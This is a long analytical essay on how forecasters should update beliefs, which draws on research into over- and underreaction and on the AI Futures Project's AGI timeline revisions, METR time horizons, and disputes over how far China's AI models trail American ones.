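Two more experiments in 2024, with 500 people each, showed the same pattern. One varied the starting probabilities. In the other, basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each possession in an imaginary game, and the researchers compared their estimates with those of a calculator based on past games. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, but the fans gave it about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter baskets less than two thirds of the proper weight. Prices in two professional markets, sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index, similarly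 moved too much when the outcome was far off, but not when it was close.

The distortion would modestly affect how people react to a cheap, near-frontier Chinese model. By the earlier illustrative figures, such a release has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 for a state sprint and 0.1 for the claim that chip controls keep Chinese labs over a year behind. If people treated the release like a card, they would raise their probability of a state sprint from 20% to 25%, when 24% is correct. They would lower their probability for the chip-controls claim from 50% to 16%, when 9% is correct.

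Small errors add up when the evidence comes as a stream of headlines. Suppose twenty independent news items each favour a sprint by a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Together they should raise the probability of a sprint from 20% to 40%. Someone who reads them one at a time, and overweights each as the card players did, would end at 60%. Such a reader may also seek out more weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment, in an earlier version of the paper, in which participants who could buy evidence bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

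The likelihood ratio at which people switch from overreacting to underreacting varies. It was about 1.8 with the cards, but about 1.2 according to the formula fitted to the basketball fans. A forecaster therefore can't look up whether she is likely to overreact to evidence with a ratio of 1.25.

The theory also assumes that people agree on which way the evidence points. After R1, supporters and opponents of chip controls disagreed about that. When people aren't sure which way it points, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to lean toward not updating.

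The type of question matters too. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden state of affairs and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. Judging whether Beijing has secretly begun a sprint is an inference, while predicting the score of next year's best Chinese model is a forecast. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction in complex settings, which would include most arguments about AI.

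### Testing a forecaster without knowing the answer

Researchers can calculate the right answer in experiments with cards and chips, but not for a forecast about Chinese policy. They can still check whether a forecaster changes her mind too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that a person who keeps learning should, on average, become more certain.

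They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from p to q, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

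(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of her possible values of q must be p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

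Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a Chinese sprint at 20%, then 50%, 30% and 60%. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3², or 0.22. Movement of that size should, on average, come with a 0.22 fall in uncertainty, but her forecasts imply that her uncertainty rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

This doesn't prove that she is irrational, because the news may have pointed one way and then the other. If a sprint is later confirmed, her last step, from 60% to 100%, adds 0.16 and brings the total to 0.38. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has an average total of 0.16, but the total could reach 0.38 or more in up to 42% of cases. Her total would have to exceed 3.2, which would take about 36 swings of 30 points each, for the same argument to put the chance of a total that large below 5%. Small movements on a single path can never prove that a forecaster is too stubborn, since she may have received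 little evidence.

Even people who update correctly sometimes reverse their forecasts, but across many forecasts, their total movement should roughly equal the reduction in their uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin tested this on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a lasting habit. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

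### Small, frequent revisions

The 3,000 forecasters took part in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used the project's data to study how good forecasters update. It followed 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date.

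Forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked. The researchers scored each forecast by doubling the square of the probability given to the wrong answer, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.5. To avoid circular results, they measured updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

The average forecaster made one initial forecast and one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. A forecaster with average habits and no training could expect a score of 0.36. One who typically revised by 10 points could expect 0.33, and one who revised by 31 points could expect 0.39. Update frequency had an effect of about the same size. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse. The tournament's best 2%, whom the organisers called superforecasters and put into teams, made 5.1 forecasts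 per question and revised by 11 points on average.

The researchers tested whether everyone should take smaller steps by recalculating each person's forecasts with every revision up to 30% smaller or larger than it had been. Smaller steps made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while steps 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% better. The people who took small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were already good and needed little correction.

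The best evidence that smaller revisions improve accuracy comes from training. The project gave about half of its participants, chosen at random, an hour of instruction in subjects such as base rates (how often similar events have happened before). Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions, with a range of 9% to 55%. But they didn't randomly assign the size of revisions. If training gave people better first estimates, it would have improved their accuracy and reduced their need to revise, even if small revisions did nothing by themselves.

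Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post about a 2021 paper that Tetlock co-wrote, offers a similar explanation. Most known ways of improving forecasts work by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. A less noisy forecaster's estimates jump around less, so her small revisions could be a by-product of her accuracy.

Frequent revision is more likely to help directly. Frequent updaters were no better than others on their first forecasts but much better on their last ones, as we would expect if they were taking in news along the way. They also logged in more often, read more and knew more about politics. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another study of such forecasters, found that frequent updating predicted accuracy, as did open-mindedness and time spent deliberating. Forecasters would gain nothing by changing their numbers every week without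 reading anything new.

The recalculated paths suggest that most people moved slightly too little, while the movement test indicates that they moved too much. Both can be true of the same person. Suppose the evidence should take a forecaster from 40% to 80% in four steps of 10 points, but she instead goes to 60%, then 45%, then 75%, then 65%. Her movement, measured as the sum of her squared changes, is about four times what it should have been, yet she ends 15 points short.

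### "Only the timing was off"

Before the tournaments, Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political forecasts from 284 experts, and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked some of them in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Experts who turned out to be wrong usually lowered their confidence by less than their earlier answers implied they should. He listed seven ways they defended themselves. Each defense can be fair under certain conditions, which a reader can often check.

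| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my prediction never arose | The expert named those conditions beforehand |
| Something unrelated intervened | The expert would accept the same excuse from a rival |
| It almost happened | There is a record of how close it came |
| Only the timing was off | The expert had given later dates a real probability |
| Nobody can predict such things | The original forecast was suitably unsure |
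| It was the right mistake to make | The expert had said which error would be worse |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | The expert's other forecasts come true about as often as stated |

"It almost happened" is a good defence for experts who wrongly predicted that Quebec would vote for independence in 1995. Voters rejected it by only 50.6% to 49.4%, so an expert who had given independence a 60% chance lost much less credibility than if voters had rejected it by 70% to 30%. By the same reasoning, an expert who had called independence impossible should have become less confident in their judgment, even though their prediction was correct.

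The timing defence is often partly right. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that China will start a crash AI programme within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and assumes that outsiders would notice it. Five years pass with no sign of one. That rules out half of her original 50%, so the chance of a programme starting in the remaining five years is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. She can fairly say that it may still come, but she should be less confident than before. She could stay at 50% only if she had originally given the first five years no chance.

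Vague forecasts make all seven defences easier, because nobody can say how wrong the forecaster was. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, notes that "might happen" can mean a 10% or 90% probability, depending on context. A tournament avoids this by requiring a number, a deadline and a rule for settling the question.

### From months to decades

Half of the questions that Atanasov and colleagues studied closed within 81 days. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that the competing teams in IARPA's tournament all worked on the same questions, which ran from a few weeks to several months. The 515 forecasters attempted an average of 113 questions each and could learn from the scores. Someone who worked on twenty-year questions one after another would see about two answers in a career.

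The kind of question may also have favoured small revisions. In 73% of the classified cases, the question asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and it didn't. For such a question, it is often right to lower the probability a little each week. Among the other questions, small revisions were not a statistically reliable sign of accuracy, though only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. The researchers warn that their results may not apply where large, sudden changes are common, as in drug trials.

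Forecasts of AGI by a given year do have deadlines. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, with the same risk each year, a year without it should lower the chance of AGI by the original deadline to about 16%, even if they learn nothing else. But progress in AI also brings news that can justify a large update. A confirmed Chinese crash programme would be more like a trial result than a shift in public mood, and a forecaster would be wrong to move by only 10 points because good forecasters take small steps.

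Tournament forecasters and AGI forecasters also have different motives. Atanasov and colleagues point out that few of their mostly American participants had strong feelings about who would lead Zimbabwe. People who forecast AGI often work for AI companies, invest in them or campaign against them, and some have built careers on arguing for one view. The tournament results probably understate how hard it is for such people to change their minds.

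The research on weak evidence suggests the opposite risk, that people update too much. Prices in the options market moved too much even a few months before the outcome, when each day's news was weak evidence about it. Most daily AI news is even weaker evidence about what will happen in twenty years, so people who follow it closely may overreact. This is a long extrapolation from contracts that expire within months, and nobody has measured how people update across a large set of forecasts that took decades to resolve.

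The movement test can help before questions resolve, because it works on any period of a forecast, but it needs probabilities. If a forecaster gives only an expected year for AGI, and changes it from 2045 to 2032 and then to 2040, we can't use the test to tell whether she moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be common for a rational person if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. If the forecaster instead gave the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 at each revision, anyone could add up her movement now. A convincing result would still need many forecasters, or many questions, that don't all respond to the same few events.

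## How have AI forecasters revised their views in practice?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", have kept an unusually full public record of their changing AGI forecasts. Both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Their recent revisions mostly followed new evidence about how well AI writes software or how much it speeds up AI research. They did not mention DeepSeek in any of the reasons they recorded. Other forecasters moved in the opposite direction in the same months, often because they were answering a different question.

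### Two forecasters' records

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The table shows some of their revisions up to the end of 2025, taken from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each year is the forecaster's median, which means they saw a 50% chance of AGI arriving by then.

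| Forecaster | When | Median moved | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | Faster progress than expected on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| Lifland | December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model; high scores on a test of research tasks |
| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
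| Lifland | July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model; a study in which AI slowed programmers down |
| Kokotajlo | August 2025 | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| Lifland | November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | End of 2029 to 2030 | Slower progress than in "AI 2027" |

The largest revisions are the least well explained. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 to 2030 in 2020. But the 2050 figure was reconstructed later from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the 2030 figure was his date for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Lifland moved his forecast from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. He no longer remembers exactly why, though he thinks GPT-4 probably had something to do with it. The twelve-year change may have been right, but nobody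 can now check whether the reason for it was good enough.

Forecasters sometimes revise their views because of other people's opinions. In 2021 Lifland gave less weight to early dates for AGI because he thought people who expected it soon were more likely to work on AI safety. Three years later he moved his own date earlier, partly because he had spent a lot of time with such people. Their views were evidence if they knew things he didn't, but if they had only read the same papers, he was counting those papers twice.

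Newspapers made the 2025 revisions look bigger than they were. "AI 2027" is set in the year its authors considered most likely (the mode), but the median can be much later. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and smaller chances in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's AGI median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

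### METR's time horizon

Both men rely heavily on a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take a different amount of time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

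The time horizons on METR's graph have grown exponentially, so forecasters can extend the line to the task length they think a milestone requires. In a comment under *AI 2027*, one of its authors says they had formed their views and nearly finished writing before METR published the graph, though critics sometimes assume the forecast started from it.

Corrections to METR's measurements have changed forecast dates only slightly. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut sets the trend back only about six weeks. The bigger problem is that the best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so their measured horizons depend on the few that remain. In May 2026 METR said its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model's horizon could be anywhere from 16 to 64 hours, the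 uncertainty is two doublings, or eight months of progress at the four-month rate. Forecasters then can't tell whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Long tasks in a test also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, both of which real projects often lack.

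### April 2026: earlier by about 18 months

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a narrower milestone than AGI, the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

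Kokotajlo and Lifland gave four main reasons for revising their forecasts. They switched to a new version of METR's test suite, added three new models to the data, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered from three years to one year the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

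A simple calculation suggests that Kokotajlo's reasons roughly account for the size of his revision. Suppose the best 80% horizon at the time was one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at his new one. Reaching a one-year horizon takes only 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. The faster rate and the shorter horizon together bring the date forward by about 25 months if the doubling time then stays constant. His model lets progress accelerate, which reduces the effect of each change, so a revision of about 18 months is reasonable. By the same calculation, Lifland's new doubling time explains about a year of his revision. The rest could come from other factors they mention, such as the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding tool.

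The four reasons are not fully independent. Three of them concern METR's data, and Opus 4.6 appears both in that data and in Kokotajlo's lower requirement. Counting it twice is justified only if he learned something from working with the model that its METR score didn't capture.

Forecasters can also revise forecasts like these by thinking again. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed himself between the two men, then looked at his numbers and decided he was close to Lifland. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasts more certain. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if progress turned out slow. The movement test also requires this of a rational forecaster.

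### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project could grade its "AI 2027" scenario because the scenario gave dates and quantities. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress up to early 2026 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In mid-2025, the best model scored 74.5% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

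The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the grades. They preferred to average by category, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for METR's 80% horizon depends on which forecast progress is compared with. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.

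The worst grade, 17%, was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. One author explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, the starting point. It did so after reading about a METR experiment, published after the scenario was written, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. The low grade is therefore weak evidence that uplift grew slowly.

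Dividing the scenario's timelines by the estimated pace of progress gives a forecast. An event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 31 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 27 months at 75%. This calculation assumes a constant pace, although the scenario is about progress speeding up. It also gives no evidence about whether later steps will happen at all. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, partly because it had dropped some old predictions from the comparison.

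### August and November 2026

In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, by extending the trends in AI companies' revenue and in coding uplift. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

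The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. If uplift was only 1.2, the gain has to rise from 0.2 to 19, and the date slips to about May 2029. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since it came from a METR study whose researchers thought the result was too low. Anthropic's staff reported a much higher figure of 4 times in April 2026, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But those two figures are hard to compare, because the earlier one was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a different kind of average. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long a task takes.

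Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before he chose his inputs for uplift.

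In August, the medians moved only slightly earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%. A forecaster who becomes more certain can move the median earlier while lowering the chance of a very early date, by shifting probability from the extremes toward the middle. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo told an interviewer that summer that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

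Three months later the group made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group also gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

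Under their own model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. To update, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of those futures.

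This method treats an uncertain estimate as an observation. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI still accounts for 80% of the total on a logarithmic scale, a total of 1.3 implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.2, no higher than the figure for May. Suppose METR's report was eight times as likely with a true figure of at least 1.7 as with a lower one. Starting from the model's 4%, the odds rise to 0.04/0.96 × 8, or one to three, which is a probability of 25%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely.

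Lifland and colleagues could reply that their model was never their only source of belief, and that a result to which it assigned such a low probability is a reason to distrust the model. They looked for what was wrong with it but reached no strong conclusion. They also tried simpler methods, such as extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and most of these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of the methods used Anthropic's own figures, so they aren't an independent check on a report about Anthropic. The evidence supports moving the date earlier, but moving it by three years requires a lot of confidence in one estimate with a wide range.

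In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the revisions were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the companies' claims should have made most of their revision before the report came out. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now overreacting.

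Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts should move the other way. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier than in METR's tests. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or "AI 2027" would suggest. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. Both findings can also be true of one company, since AI that reliably does thousands of short tasks could speed up research without being able to do long ones.

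### Why the same year moved forecasts in both directions

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2040 in early 2023 to about 2030 in January 2025, according to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post about AI strategy. A reader told the AI Futures Project that the date had moved back to February 2033 by 4 September 2026. The forecast for the site's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, also moved later over 2025 and 2026, and was August 2028 in July 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, moved their dates earlier for most of 2026.

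Part of the explanation is how the questions define AGI. Metaculus's harder question requires one system to do several things, including assembling a complicated model car. Progress in coding agents doesn't show that robots are close to managing this. The easier question refers to a form of the Turing test used for the Loebner Prize, which was last held in 2019, so forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will run a suitable test. An AI could take over Anthropic's research before either question is resolved.

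Small differences in a question's wording can change forecasts more than new evidence does. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, a large change for a single year, though one that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the combined forecast was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, more than five times the 13-year revision.

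Forecasts can also be conditional on different assumptions. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. Some of the authors had already been assuming this, although the group's documents implied otherwise. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 without one and 20% with one. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Assuming no slowdown therefore moves her median from after the end of 2029 to before it, without any change in her beliefs.

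Forecasters who agree on the question may still have expected different amounts of progress. If a year brings 10 points of improvement on some index, a forecaster who expected 14 should move her date later, and one who expected 6 should move hers earlier. Kokotajlo began 2025 with a median of 2027, so progress at 65% of the pace in "AI 2027" fell short of his expectations. The same progress would have greatly surprised many participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and its AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

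Faster benchmark gains don't necessarily mean that AGI is closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But some people expect rapid benchmark gains and still think AGI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Forecasters overestimated some of the 2025 gains, but the paper suggests that this gave them, as a group, little reason to revise their timelines.

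### Did DeepSeek move anyone's date?

In the available records, no timeline forecaster gave DeepSeek as the reason for moving an AGI date. Kokotajlo changed his date in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 came out, but he made it a year later. He credited the argument about benchmarks and real work, and thought that a slowdown in pretraining, the first phase of training, had probably shaped his intuitions. Lifland made his date one year earlier between December 2024 and April 2025 because of his own model's results. DeepSeek may have influenced forecasters who didn't record it, but records this detailed would probably show an effect of several years.

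The forecasters had good reason not to change their dates much. They predict when the first company will reach a milestone, and DeepSeek's R1 followed a model that OpenAI had released. The efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 could justify making a date three or four months earlier at most.

*The Game Board has been Flipped* listed DeepSeek separately from the reasons to expect AGI soon. After R1, it lowered its estimate of the American lead to between 3 and 12 months, from the accepted figure of about two years. It also concluded that algorithmic advantages were hard to keep and that export controls might not have time to work. One person replying to the post thought DeepSeek would probably delay AGI, and compared the leading companies to a drug maker whose rivals can copy its products. If copying is that easy, investors have less reason to pay for the next advance. Spending on data centres rose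 sharply in 2025, so any such effect was not strong enough to show in the totals.

### Who was wrong about China?

In 2025 a member of the forum LessWrong collected forecasts in which well-known people in the AI safety community had, in his view, underestimated China. He asked why a community devoted to updating on evidence had published no post-mortems. Several of the people he quoted replied.

Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, had said on a podcast two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. He defended this as a description of the situation at the time, comparing it to correctly saying in 2006 that there was no recession. But policymakers in 2023 needed to know how long the situation would last, and he had given no date. Garrison Lovely, who had criticised the US-China Commission's report for lacking evidence, replied that he had never claimed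 China was definitely not racing. This defence is sound, because his complaint was about the report's contents.

Lovely had also shared a comment by the essayist Gwern, who argued that Chinese science was bad at daring leaps but capable of excellent follow-up work. Gwern also said there was no Chinese Manhattan Project, and that nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top. Lovely thought DeepSeek hadn't clearly refuted Gwern's view of Chinese science, but admitted that the claim about China's lack of interest and investment had held up less well.

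The critic then asked Lovely what would change his mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as moving large amounts of computing power into state-owned or state-contracted projects, and quoted the scenario in "AI 2027" in which a single Chinese collective controls almost half of the country's AI computing power. He invited the critic to propose other thresholds. The critic answered that a race didn't need a central project and that China had "obviously" caught up. Neither could have shown the other to be wrong, because the critic was judging the quality of Chinese models and Lovely the conduct of the state.

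Sorting the forecasts by what they were about gives a clearer result.

| Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-Western countries pose no appreciable risk (Leahy) | Failed as a guide to the following years, though it had no date |
| China lacks the resources to compete on AGI (an earlier LessWrong post) | Failed, since its models trail by four to eight months |
| China has no interest in competing on AGI (the same post) | Failed for companies; still stands for a state sprint |
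| The United States is about two years ahead (common view before R1) | Failed |
| China can follow quickly and catch up a few years later (Gwern) | Stands, though the delay has been months |
| There is no Chinese Manhattan Project (Gwern) | Stands, as far as outsiders can tell |
| China will be about six months behind in 2026 ("AI 2027") | Stands |
| China will centralise its AI computing power by mid-2026 ("AI 2027") | Failed |
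| China will mobilise once AGI is obvious (Aschenbrenner) | Too vague to fail without a date or a test of "obvious" |

The critic was right that many people had underestimated Chinese companies, but he also wrote that China was now in the lead, which independent tests contradict. He treated strong open models as proof that the state was racing. "AI 2027" judged China's lag well but overestimated what Beijing would do, predicting that it would merge the country's AI projects. Its authors graded that prediction in August 2026, writing that they would probably have heard if the merger had happened.

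The AI Futures Project's grade for its prediction of China's AI lag shows how much such judgements can depend on the measure. An early copy of the August text, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the lag at about four months on Epoch AI's index. It suggested that the true lag was larger, because four months would mean that China already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The version on the project's blog gives seven months. Both versions call the prediction of six months "basically right".

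One participant in the LessWrong dispute said that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before V3, so a correct forecast would have had to say that some unknown Chinese laboratory would soon do something great. He thought such a forecast too vague to be worth making. But a forecaster could have been specific without naming a laboratory, for example by giving a probability in 2023 that at least one Chinese model would be within a year of the best American model on a stated test by the end of 2025.

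## What should a forecaster do when the next surprise arrives?

Before the next surprise arrives, a forecaster should write down questions that can be resolved, a probability for each, and the evidence that would change it. When a new model comes out, she should check what outsiders have verified, estimate how likely the results were under several explanations, and revise each probability separately. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is a useful case to work through because estimates of its lag behind American models ranged from a couple of weeks to about six months.

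### Write questions that can resolve

"China is catching up" can't be right or wrong until someone names a measure, a date and a rule for counting. The rule matters a good deal. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates K3's lag in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, American models had reached K3's level about one and a half months earlier. On Epoch AI's index the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months between smooth trend lines fitted to each country's best models. These lags all look backward. A forward-looking lag counts how long Chinese models will take to reach a level that American models have already reached, and scaling01 put it at 11 months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

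A forecaster who hadn't chosen a rule could pick whichever number suited her. A better question would be: "Take the Chinese model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index on 16 July 2027. When it came out, how many months had passed since an American model first scored at least as high?" She should also write down how she will settle the question if Epoch AI changes its method or stops publishing, since Artificial Analysis changed its method in autumn 2026. The wording is still too loose if two people who disagree about China also disagree about which result would settle the question.

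### Record a probability before the event

A forecaster should write down a probability, a date and a reason for each possible answer, because people misremember what they expected. The best starting point is how often something has happened before. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. A forecaster who expects a lag of one month next year should be able to explain what has changed.

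Recorded guesses were useful in the first days after K3's release. Before anyone had calculated its score on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, his readers 158 to 159, and another commentator 157 to 158. A preliminary calculation gave 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. So K3 did slightly worse on this index than its followers expected, in the same week that it made headlines as a shock.

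A forecaster can check a recorded probability by separately estimating the probability of the opposite outcome. If someone gives a 20% chance to a lag under four months and a 90% chance to a lag of four months or more, the two add up to 110%, so at least one needs to change.

### Name signposts, and what each would do

A signpost is an observation that a forecaster names in advance, along with how they would update if it occurred. The table gives one signpost for each of the five claims in the race narrative, with a deadline of the end of 2027. All the probabilities in the table are assumptions, and readers should replace them with their own.

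| Claim and starting probability | Signpost | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true / false | If seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More compute reliably gives better models: 85% | A company with under a tenth of its rivals' training compute leads Epoch AI's index for six months | 2% / 20% | 36% | 87% |
| (b) AGI arrives by the end of 2030: 30% | METR measures an 80% time horizon of at least a working month | 70% / 30% | 50% | 16% |
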